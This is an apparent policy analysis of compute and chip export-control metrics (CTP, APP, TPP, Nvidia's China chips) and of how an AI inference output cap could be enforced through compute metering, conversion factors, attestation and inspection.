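Before 1991, US export rules rated a computer by roughly how many bits it could process per second. *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence, 1989) showed that these rules could block a machine with two processors but allow one with 16 of the same processors. Its example was based on an earlier version of the limits for China, which capped the rating at 100 million bits per second. Each processor was rated at 88 million. The 16 processors each had their own memory, so the rules rated them separately, and each was under the limit. The two processors shared a memory, so the rules added their ratings, counting the second at 75%, for a total of 154 million.

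CTP replaced this measure in 1991. Its unit was a million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In simplified form, the rating of one processor was:

rating = peak operations per second, in millions × (1/3 + bits per number ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. A processor that could complete 3,000 million 64-bit operations a second was rated at 3,000 MTOPS, about the same as the fastest mass-market chips of mid-2000. Under further rules for machines with several processors, a computer with four chips of 6,100 MTOPS each was rated at about 24,000 MTOPS.

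In 1991, the computer designer Gordon Bell attacked the formula in *If You Like Pointless Exercises* because no machine could deliver its CTP. A machine that was fast at logical operations on 16-bit data could get the same rating as one that did 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which mattered far more for designing weapons. Bell wanted thresholds based on one or two benchmarks that manufacturers already used, and a limit that changed over time.

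Officials raised the limit mainly because ordinary chips kept exceeding it. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, it was 7,000 MTOPS in 1996. In August 2000, officials set it at 28,000 because they expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), the Commerce Department office in charge of these rules, then raised it to 190,000, 27 times the 1996 limit.

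The GAO, Congress's audit office, objected that information about availability did not help legislators judge the danger. Its *Export Controls* (2000) found that the president's report on the new limit discussed only 22 of 172 known military uses and did not assess how any of them would affect national security. The office made similar complaints in *Export Controls* (2002) and *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). A cap on AI output could likewise stop reflecting the danger if legislators added reference units whenever large operators reached the limit.

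### Why the rules kept to data sheets

In *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations* (Bailey, Brooks and colleagues, 1988), a committee of experts from NASA, the national laboratories and the National Bureau of Standards proposed four sets of tests that an independent laboratory could run. One was solving 1,000 linear equations, and the others covered vector arithmetic, one-at-a-time arithmetic and logical operations.

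Each set would have its own limit. The committee reasoned that a combined score makes sense only if the exporter knows what mix of operations the buyer will run, which it usually doesn't. It also assumed that the buyer was an adversary who had picked a machine well suited to its purpose, so the score for ordinary arithmetic would be the average of the best three of five results. For most tests, the committee would multiply one processor's result by the number of processors, as if they never slowed each other down. Two members were uneasy about this because real programs might rarely come close to perfect scaling. The plan supports basing an AI operator's allowance on its most efficient group of tasks, since an operator can also choose work that suits its system.

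Commerce adopted CTP instead. When its technical advisers considered the Linpack benchmark in 2000, they pointed out that a different operating system would change the result, and that an exporter might not know which one the buyer would use. Industry representatives told GAO that companies would never agree on which benchmarks to use, and that designers could get around any benchmark once it was in the rules.

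The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says that a rating for export control must be a single number that is easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. The guide acknowledges that better compilers and tuning can double a program's speed on the same machine. They don't change the peak figure, which is a ceiling that no software can exceed.

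The objection about operating systems is weak for AI because testers would run the operator's own installation. The other two objections apply, and designers would probably find ways around an AI test sooner than around a hardware benchmark.

CTP did not account for the time a processor spent waiting for memory or the speed of the connections inside the machine. Experts who met in 1997 found that delivered performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer studied which military problems needed high-performance computers. According to GAO, they warned that MTOPS was only a rough guide, because a program that ran on one machine might not run on another with a higher rating.

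For AI systems, the corresponding error would be much larger. After two years of threefold annual gains, systems with the same rated FLOP/s could differ ninefold in output. A twofold error in a data-sheet formula may be tolerable, but a ninefold error defeats the purpose of the limit. The case for measuring is therefore stronger for AI than it was for supercomputers.

GAO also reported an idea for a limit that would update itself. Exporters would need a licence for any computer fast enough to make the list of the world's 500 most powerful, or to rank above some higher place on it. The list already used a public benchmark, so nobody would have had to forecast progress. But a limit tied to a ranking rises with the whole field, and a frozen reference model is meant to prevent that rise.

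### Identical processors with different ratings

Clusters undermined CTP the most. By 2000, people were linking ordinary computers into systems of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. Networking added only 10–30% to the cost of the computers, but these clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading supercomputers of comparable design.

APP, which the US and 39 other states in the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls agreed in December 2005, didn't try to count these clusters. The formula is:

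APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit floating-point operations per second)

The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The limit in 2006 was 0.75 WT. The examples below use figures from the official guide.

| Machine | Processors | Peak of each, in trillions per second | Weight | APP, in WT |
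|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E | 1,024 vector processors | 0.018 | 0.9 | 16.6 |
| Cray XT3 | 1,024 AMD Opterons | 0.0052 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Cluster on an ordinary Ethernet network | 1,024 AMD Opteron cores | 0.0052 | 0.3 | 0.006 |

The Cray XT3 needed a licence but the cluster did not, although their cores had the same peak speed, because the rules counted only one four-core node of any cluster that used a standard network. Governments' inability to control standard networking equipment, which was sold all over the world, explains this rule better than the XT3's extra usefulness does. Its special network made it more useful, but hardly 256 times more useful. An AI authority would be tempted to make a similar exception for inference spread over many small sites, and operators would then move their work there.

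The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that officials chose the weights, 0.9 and 0.3, after analysing applications and Linpack results. They ran the benchmarks once for each class of machine, and exporters then needed only a data sheet.

An authority could copy this by publishing one conversion factor for each class of AI system, perhaps defined by size and release date. This method would be cheap and hard for any one operator to distort, but systems within a class would differ widely, and the factors would go out of date within months. The method would work best as a refinement of the default factor for untested operators.

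### Total Processing Performance

APP gives a chip that can't do 64-bit arithmetic a rating of zero, however fast it is otherwise. That suited simulations of weapons and aircraft. AI models, however, mostly run on 16-bit or shorter numbers, so in October 2022 the US added a measure for AI chips:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the calculation for Nvidia's H200, which performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,832.

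Regulators have therefore changed their minds twice about short numbers. CTP counted them at a discount. The 2006 rule dropped them because cheap chips had gained fast short-number instructions for multimedia, which inflated those chips' ratings by up to a factor of two. TPP brought them back. Each choice suited the work that worried officials at the time. An AI authority would likewise need to revise the tasks in its basket as its concerns change.

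Officials also reversed their position on memory. In 2006, they rejected formulas that included memory or network bandwidth, because these were hard to define or needed confidential data from manufacturers. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) added a memory bandwidth limit alongside the TPP limit. Exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second became eligible for case-by-case review if they meet further conditions. Officials still presume they will refuse a licence for most other controlled chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

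The new limits are close to the specifications of existing products. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, 1% below the limit.

### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia had spent the previous three years designing chips to fit the rules. The 2022 rule covered only chips that had a rating of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a rating of 4,992 and a transfer speed of 600. Within weeks the company announced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same arithmetic speed but a transfer speed of 400. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the H100. Slower links hamper training across thousands of chips but matter much less for running a model on a few.

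In October 2023, the US dropped the condition on transfer speed, so both chips needed a licence. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips. Nvidia's next design, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The rule would have covered the H20 if its TPP had been 2,400 or its density 3.2.

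The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but it has faster memory, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. This matters because a model has to read its weights from memory to produce each token. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters that take up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read them 57 times a second and the H100 48 times, so for a single user the H20 is faster. If the chip serves several users together, one reading of the weights yields a token for each of them, until the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck:

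| Users served at once | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 119% |
| 30 | 1,700 | 1,400 | 119% |
| 100 | 2,100 | 4,800 | 44% |
| 300 | 2,100 | 14,100 | 15% |

These are theoretical maximums, and they leave out the memory each conversation needs. Including it would favour the H20, which has 96 gigabytes to the H100's 80, while long prompts would favour the H100, because reading them depends mostly on arithmetic. The H20's score of 0.75 on the index mentioned earlier is within the range of these results.

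In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, though it later allowed sales again. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but over 40% more memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that exports at the maximum permitted level would raise China's total processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline, and its inference capacity by even more.

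The 2026 rule may make it harder to design a chip around the limits. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes the rule as applying to chips already on sale in the United States on 13 January 2026. On that reading, a new chip designed to fall just within the limits wouldn't qualify.

### Ratings for things that change

A formula also works well for chips because the manufacturer can't easily understate the inputs. Buyers want to know how fast a chip is, so a company that printed a low figure on the data sheet would lose sales. Under the APP rules, if a manual or brochure claims that a computer can do several operations at once, the calculation has to assume that it can. An AI operator has no comparable need to publish how many tasks its system completes per operation.

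A chip's peak speed also stays the same after the sale. Officials can rate an H20 once, and the result holds for every H20, whoever owns it and whatever software it runs. The closest thing to a model update in the APP guide is a computer whose maker can unlock extra speed for a fee. Under the guide, such a computer is rated as shipped and rated again if the owner buys the upgrade.

In 2000, experts suggested to GAO that officials rate computers by the performance an owner could later reach by adding processors. A machine with four processor slots and one processor would count as a four-processor machine. This works for hardware because the slots are easy to count. It is hard to apply to an AI system because nobody can say in advance how much a new prompt, a fine-tuned version or better tools will add to the system's output, and an operator may change all of these in the same week.

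An indexed cap can still rely partly on published specifications, which give the rated FLOP/s of both the test hardware and the operator's installed chips. Only the number of accepted tasks has to be measured. An operator that disputes its rating would be disputing only that number, and inspectors could keep counting its chips in the meantime.

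## Enforcing the limit through metered compute

Testers can measure an AI system's output only every few months, but inspectors can check its compute every day.

### Why compute is easier to police than output

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Outsiders can detect it, because large clusters need buildings and a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count it. Governments can withhold it by blocking chip sales, which works because few firms supply the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips below 14 nanometres, the most advanced generations. *Training Compute Thresholds* adds that a cloud provider can verify how much compute a customer used without disclosing the customer's secrets.

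Suppose the law ignored compute and simply forbade an operator to complete more than 20,000 accepted tasks an hour. Inspectors would lose all of these advantages:

| What inspectors need | Raw compute cap | Purely output-based limit |
|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Chips, multiplied by their rated speed | Tasks, which they would have to define and grade in every customer's work |
| Something to detect | Power, heat and buildings | Nothing physical, since a better system can triple output on the same chips |
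| Something to withhold | Chips | Software, which anyone can copy |
| Few suppliers to watch | A handful of chipmakers | Everyone who can write a better prompt or tool |

Counting tasks would also mean reading customers' requests. Ansari considers this legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and it is unclear whether privacy law would allow it.

Inference compute is harder to police than training compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

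Better efficiency makes the problem worse. In the running example, the reference model needs about 1,000 H100s to produce 1,000 reference units. If efficiency triples every year, a single H100 could do the same work after a little over six years, and inspectors would have to find individual chips. With a cap of 100,000 units, this would happen about four years later. Any limit that holds the amount of work constant would have the same problem, however the law expresses it.

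### Testers set the factor and meters enforce it

A hybrid scheme would state the limit as output but enforce it as compute. Once testers have certified a system's conversion factor, an inspector needs only the resulting compute allowance and a list of the chips. For the newer system in the example, the allowance is about 330 H100s. A later test may change the allowance without changing the inspector's work.

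*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* proposes a similar arrangement for training. It uses a compute threshold to trigger a pause, rather than capability evaluations, because evaluations can't cover unknown dangers. Regulators can still use evaluations to lower the threshold when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best. If the compute needed had halved, for example, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would become 5 × 10^24. The paper recommends a substantial safety margin because evaluations are imprecise, and it doesn't specify which ones to use.

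The European Commission has a similar power to update its training threshold. The law's text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the Commission can raise or lower the threshold. As of 27 July 2026, it was still the original 10^25 FLOP.

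The procedure is slow for a technical correction. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 97*, the Commission must consult experts from every member state, and either the European Parliament or the Council can block the change. *Chapter XI* of the Act gives them three months to object, which they can extend by another three. If efficiency triples every year, it grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 in that time.

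However, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). In April 2026, he wrote that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, though tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

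Raising a threshold can make sense if it only selects models for scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* points out that a fixed threshold covers more small companies as training becomes more efficient, and that regulators may learn that some of the models it covers pose little risk. An output cap has a different purpose, and updating its conversion factors shouldn't require a political decision each time. Legislators could vote on the number of reference units, and the testing authority could publish new factors as technical findings that operators could appeal.

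### Measuring an operator's compute

The simplest way to meter compute is to list the chips. Inspectors add up the rated speed of every AI chip that is switched on and compare the total with the allowance. They can seal idle racks and check the list against electricity use. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 330 of them draw at most about 230 kilowatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. If an operator listed 330 H100s but its chips drew 700 kilowatts, it would have to explain the difference.

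*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as deployable today, at least for coarse detection. It gives the same rating to cloud providers' billing records, which show chip types and hours used but don't cover chips that a company owns and runs itself.

Counting operations on the chip would be more exact. The H100 already has counters for this, but they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware, so an operator could probably falsify their readings. Engineers have proposed more secure designs. One would spread some 10,000 tiny security blocks across each chip, using less than 1% of its area. Another would put a separate guard processor in a tamper-proof case with the chip. On-chip metering still needs research. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and widespread use would take a further four years. A cap that started before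 then would have to rely on chip counts.

Secure meters would allow prepaid licences. Under one proposal, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. The authority could issue licences for the newer system's allowance of 1.2 × 10^21 operations an hour. Monthly licences would be easier to administer, but they would let an operator save up operations for a burst.

The meter would also have to measure compute the same way as the test. If it counted operations actually performed while the conversion factor used rated FLOP/s, an operator whose chips run at 40% of their rated speed could switch on 2.5 times as many chips as the authority intended.

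Chips that do other work are a bigger problem. The operator of the newer system might claim that its remaining 670 H100s are training a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting for checking that nobody conducts a forbidden training run. The operator declares what its chips did, and inspectors verify the declarations to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. The same method could show that an operator isn't doing extra inference.

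One of the more promising technical checks, Scher and Thiergart's proposed limit on the bandwidth between groups of chips, can't enforce a cap on inference because it hampers large training runs but still allows efficient inference. No comparable limit can stop a training cluster from running inference. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only where operators cooperated. Training can also include a lot of inference, because in reinforcement learning the model produces the outputs it learns from. The law should therefore count every active AI chip towards the cap unless the operator can show that the chip isn't running inference.

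### Separate factors or one common factor

The hybrid can give each system its own conversion factor or apply one factor to everybody. A safe common factor would have to be that of the most efficient system known, since any operator might be running it. Suppose three operators have efficiency ratios of 1, 3 and 9, and each has a cap of 1,000 units:

| Efficiency ratio | Allowance with separate factors, in FLOP/s | Units delivered | Allowance with a common factor, in FLOP/s | Units delivered |
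|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 111 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^17 | 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 333 |
| 9 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 1,000 |

A common factor amounts to a raw compute cap that falls whenever the best system improves. Its great advantage is that inspectors don't need to know which model an operator runs. But it is harsh on the first operator, which loses 89% of its permitted output even though its own system hasn't changed. If the best system is proprietary, its owner can deliver nine times as much output as the first operator, and the law would help entrench the owner's lead.

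A common factor also weakens rivals' motive to report cheating. Suppose the leader secretly doubles its efficiency. With separate factors, its rivals would want the authority to find out, because the leader is delivering 2,000 units to their 1,000. With a common factor, they would do better to keep quiet, because exposing the leader would halve everyone's allowance. The second operator's would fall from 333 units to 167.

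Separate factors are therefore better for large operators that accept testing. Untested systems would get the default factor, which should include a margin for improvements since the last round of tests. If the best certified ratio is 9 and the margin is 1.32, the default allowance is 8.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 84 H100s. An operator with fewer chips than that couldn't exceed 1,000 units with any known system, so inspectors wouldn't need to check which models it ran.

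Open-weight models need a published factor because many operators run the same model. The authority could test the popular ones on common chips, let anyone submit a faster configuration, and use the fastest result. Operators would have little reason to submit one, but chipmakers would, since they like to advertise speed. Modified copies would get the default factor until someone had them tested.

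### How far efficiency can run ahead of a test

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a system tested t years ago can deliver g^t times its cap. The central estimate of g for the best systems is 3, and a pessimistic case is 10. For training, Barnett cites estimates of 3 to 60.

| Time between tests | Output at the end, 3× a year | Average output, 3× a year | Output at the end, 10× a year | Average output, 10× a year |
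|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.10× the cap | 1.05× | 1.21× | 1.10× |
| One quarter | 1.32× | 1.15× | 1.78× | 1.35× |
| Six months | 1.73× | 1.33× | 3.16× | 1.88× |

These figures assume that operators can adopt every improvement as soon as it appears. If a new model needs a certificate before use, a certified system can improve only through changes such as better prompts and tools, so a six-month term is defensible. The full rate of improvement still applies to the default factor, because somebody may build a more efficient system without telling the authority. That factor should change at least every quarter.

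Monthly tests would add little accuracy. A test with 200 shared tasks has a 95% range of 0.87 to 1.15, so it couldn't reliably detect one month of progress at the threefold rate. Monthly tests would also cost about $29 million a year, compared with about $10 million for quarterly tests, based on the $2.4 million calculated earlier for testing an expensive model at four different loads.

The authority could instead account for expected efficiency gains in the certificate by shrinking the compute allowance over time. A reduction of about 9% a month would hold output constant if efficiency tripled every year. After three months, an operator whose system hadn't improved could produce only 76% of its output cap, and it could ask for a new test to restore its allowance. Operators would then have a reason to come forward for testing, whereas under a fixed allowance they benefit from delaying it.

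### Is the tested model the one running?

Separate factors work only if inspectors can confirm that an operator is running the system that was tested. Otherwise, an operator could certify an inefficient model and deploy an efficient one.

The most direct method compares cryptographic hashes. During the test, the authority records a hash of the model's weights and code. In daily operation, the model runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware that outside software can't tamper with. The hardware hashes the files it loads and signs the result with a private key stored in the chip. Inspectors can then check that the two hashes match without seeing the weights.

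Ansari's ratings show how far off this is:

| Mechanism | Readiness | What it would tell an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation from a trusted execution environment | Near-term, roughly 2–3 years | Which model and code the chips loaded |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Needs research, roughly 5–10 years | Which model produced a given reply |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Needs research, roughly 5–10 years | The same, without revealing the model or the request |
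| Capability-evaluation report | Deployable, but only as a description | What the developer says a test found |
| Token accounting for each request | Deployable | How much text the system processed |

Google sells trusted execution environments as a cloud service and Nvidia builds them into its chips, but none of the four AI providers in the study offers them for inference through its public interface. Zero-knowledge proofs exist for small models but require far too much computation for leading models. Evaluation reports are the weakest evidence, because a company can test one model and run another. The ratings are based on whether the basic technology is in commercial use, so they give little indication of how well it resists cheating.

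Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that matching hashes in this way would take one to four years to develop. At that time, Nvidia's version for the H100 worked only on a single chip, while large models run on several. It also wasn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks.

The hash would also have to cover the operator's tools, prompts and effort settings. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 performs much better with tools, though they add nothing to its training compute. Every routine update would change the hash, so inspectors would need what Scher and Thiergart call a cryptographically secure audit trail, a tamper-resistant version history that can show whether the new version differs only slightly from the certified one. Neither the hash nor the audit trail would cover agent software that customers run themselves on the operator's model, so the test would have to assume that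 they use good software.

Until the hardware is ready, inspectors could draw requests at random from the operator's logs and rerun them on the certified model with the same random seed. They would then compare the replies, allowing for small numerical differences. If an operator used another model for 5% of its requests, 60 reruns would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it did so for 1%, the same chance would require about 300 reruns. An operator could leave those requests out of its logs, so inspectors would also have to check that the logged work accounts for the compute its chips used.

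A stricter system would let chips run only approved software. Scher and Thiergart describe an international authority that certifies one model on one type of server and issues the code for it. The chips would run nothing else. If the same chips also limited the number of operations, they could enforce the whole hybrid automatically. The system could use a guard processor like the one proposed for metering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test such a processor in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips.

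### States that don't cooperate

Most of these checks depend on an operator that keeps honest records and lets inspectors in. Ansari rated how well 20 mechanisms for governing inference would work against a state that runs its own AI systems. Seventeen were inadequate, mainly because such a state doesn't need the commercial platforms on which the mechanisms run. The other three, attestation, rate limits and signed records of tool use, offered only partial protection. Of the 20, only attestation and signed records remained adequate against a moderately capable operator.

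Intelligence services could fill some of the gap. Scher and Thiergart expect widespread economic use of a powerful system to be fairly visible, but AI research and cyber operations may be hard to detect. These are among the uses that an output cap most needs to cover.

Hardware checks can be useful without being unbreakable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends making tampering evident, as international nuclear inspectors do. A state with specialised laboratories could defeat the protections on one chip, but doing so for thousands would be impractical. A hidden flaw inserted at the factory is the greater danger, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

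A common factor, though harsh, is therefore the better choice between rival states. Each side would only have to count the other's active chips, without learning which models they run. If a state didn't trust any of the monitoring technology, it could ask to see the surplus chips switched off or disconnected. Barnett describes this as a last resort for enforcing limits on training, and it would work for an inference cap too. If a state refused inspection altogether, other countries could only restrict its supply of new chips, and it would keep the ones it already had.

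### What operators gain by hiding efficiency

Separate factors remove the reward that a raw compute cap offers for efficiency, but they leave the cost savings. Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour to run, a reference unit sells for $5 an hour, and an operator can return the chips it doesn't need:

| System | H100s in use | Units delivered | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1,000 | 1,000 | $26 million |
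| Newer system, efficiency declared | 333 | 1,000 | $38 million |
| Newer system, efficiency hidden | 1,000 | 3,000 | $114 million |

Declaring the improvement is worth $12 million a year to the operator, while hiding it is worth $88 million, assuming that the price holds when output triples. Fines and the risk of detection would have to outweigh the $76 million difference. The authority could offer a bonus for honesty, such as 10% more units for a year, but that would add less than $4 million to the operator's profit. The bonus might persuade an operator that already thought detection was likely.

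Operators might also respond by investing less in efficiency, which would help keep the limit stable. But operators below their caps would still gain from every improvement, and so would companies that sell software to others. Operators that did make progress would have less reason to publish it. The authority would then know less about the most efficient systems, and the default factor would more likely be out of date. Unpublished methods would also add to the unused algorithmic progress that operators could exploit if the cap ended.

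A common factor preserves more of the reward, because an operator that raised its ratio from 3 to the leader's 9 would legally triple its output. Only the leader would have a reason to hide further gains, though its rivals would have the reason described above to keep quiet.

### The case for lowering a raw cap on a schedule

Legislators could avoid this testing by writing a steady reduction into the law, so inspectors would only have to count chips. If legislators expected efficiency to triple every year, a cap of 10^18 FLOP/s would fall to 3.3 × 10^17 after one year and 1.1 × 10^17 after two. Operators couldn't influence the cap by underperforming on a test, and they could plan their purchases years ahead.

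The obvious weakness is that the forecast may be wrong. The table shows how much work a cap would permit compared with its first day, if the schedule assumes a threefold gain:

| True yearly gain | Fixed cap after three years | Scheduled cap after one year | Scheduled cap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54× | 3.7× | 0.51× | 0.14× |
| 2.5× | 16× | 0.83× | 0.58× |
| 3× | 27× | 1× | 1× |
| 6.75× | 308× | 2.25× | 11× |

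Even a poor forecast is usually better than none, because the scheduled cap stays closer to the original amount of work than a fixed cap does as long as the true efficiency gain exceeds about 1.7-fold a year. A yearly correction would keep the error within the range in the third column, which is comparable to the slack between tests if efficiency grows fast.

*Training Compute Thresholds* notes that the EU and the US both chose fixed thresholds for regulators to update, though a law could also make a threshold change automatically. For a cap, automatic change has a political advantage. The EU's threshold stays the same until the Commission acts, which it hasn't. A scheduled reduction would tighten the limit even if legislators did nothing, so operators would have to persuade them to stop it.

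*Training Compute Thresholds* also gives a reason to lower a limit more slowly than efficiency improves. If defences against misuse get better, society may be able to tolerate more AI work. Legislators might therefore halve the limit each year even if they expected efficiency to triple. Permitted work would then grow by 50% a year.

Like a common factor, a schedule costs operators with inefficient systems the most output. It also can't respond to a sudden jump in efficiency until the next correction. Certificates could address the first problem. The scheduled cap would be the default allowance, and an operator that thought its system was less efficient than the schedule assumed could apply for a test. The authority could start with the schedule as soon as it could count chips, and add certificates once it had testers and a reliable way to check which model was running.
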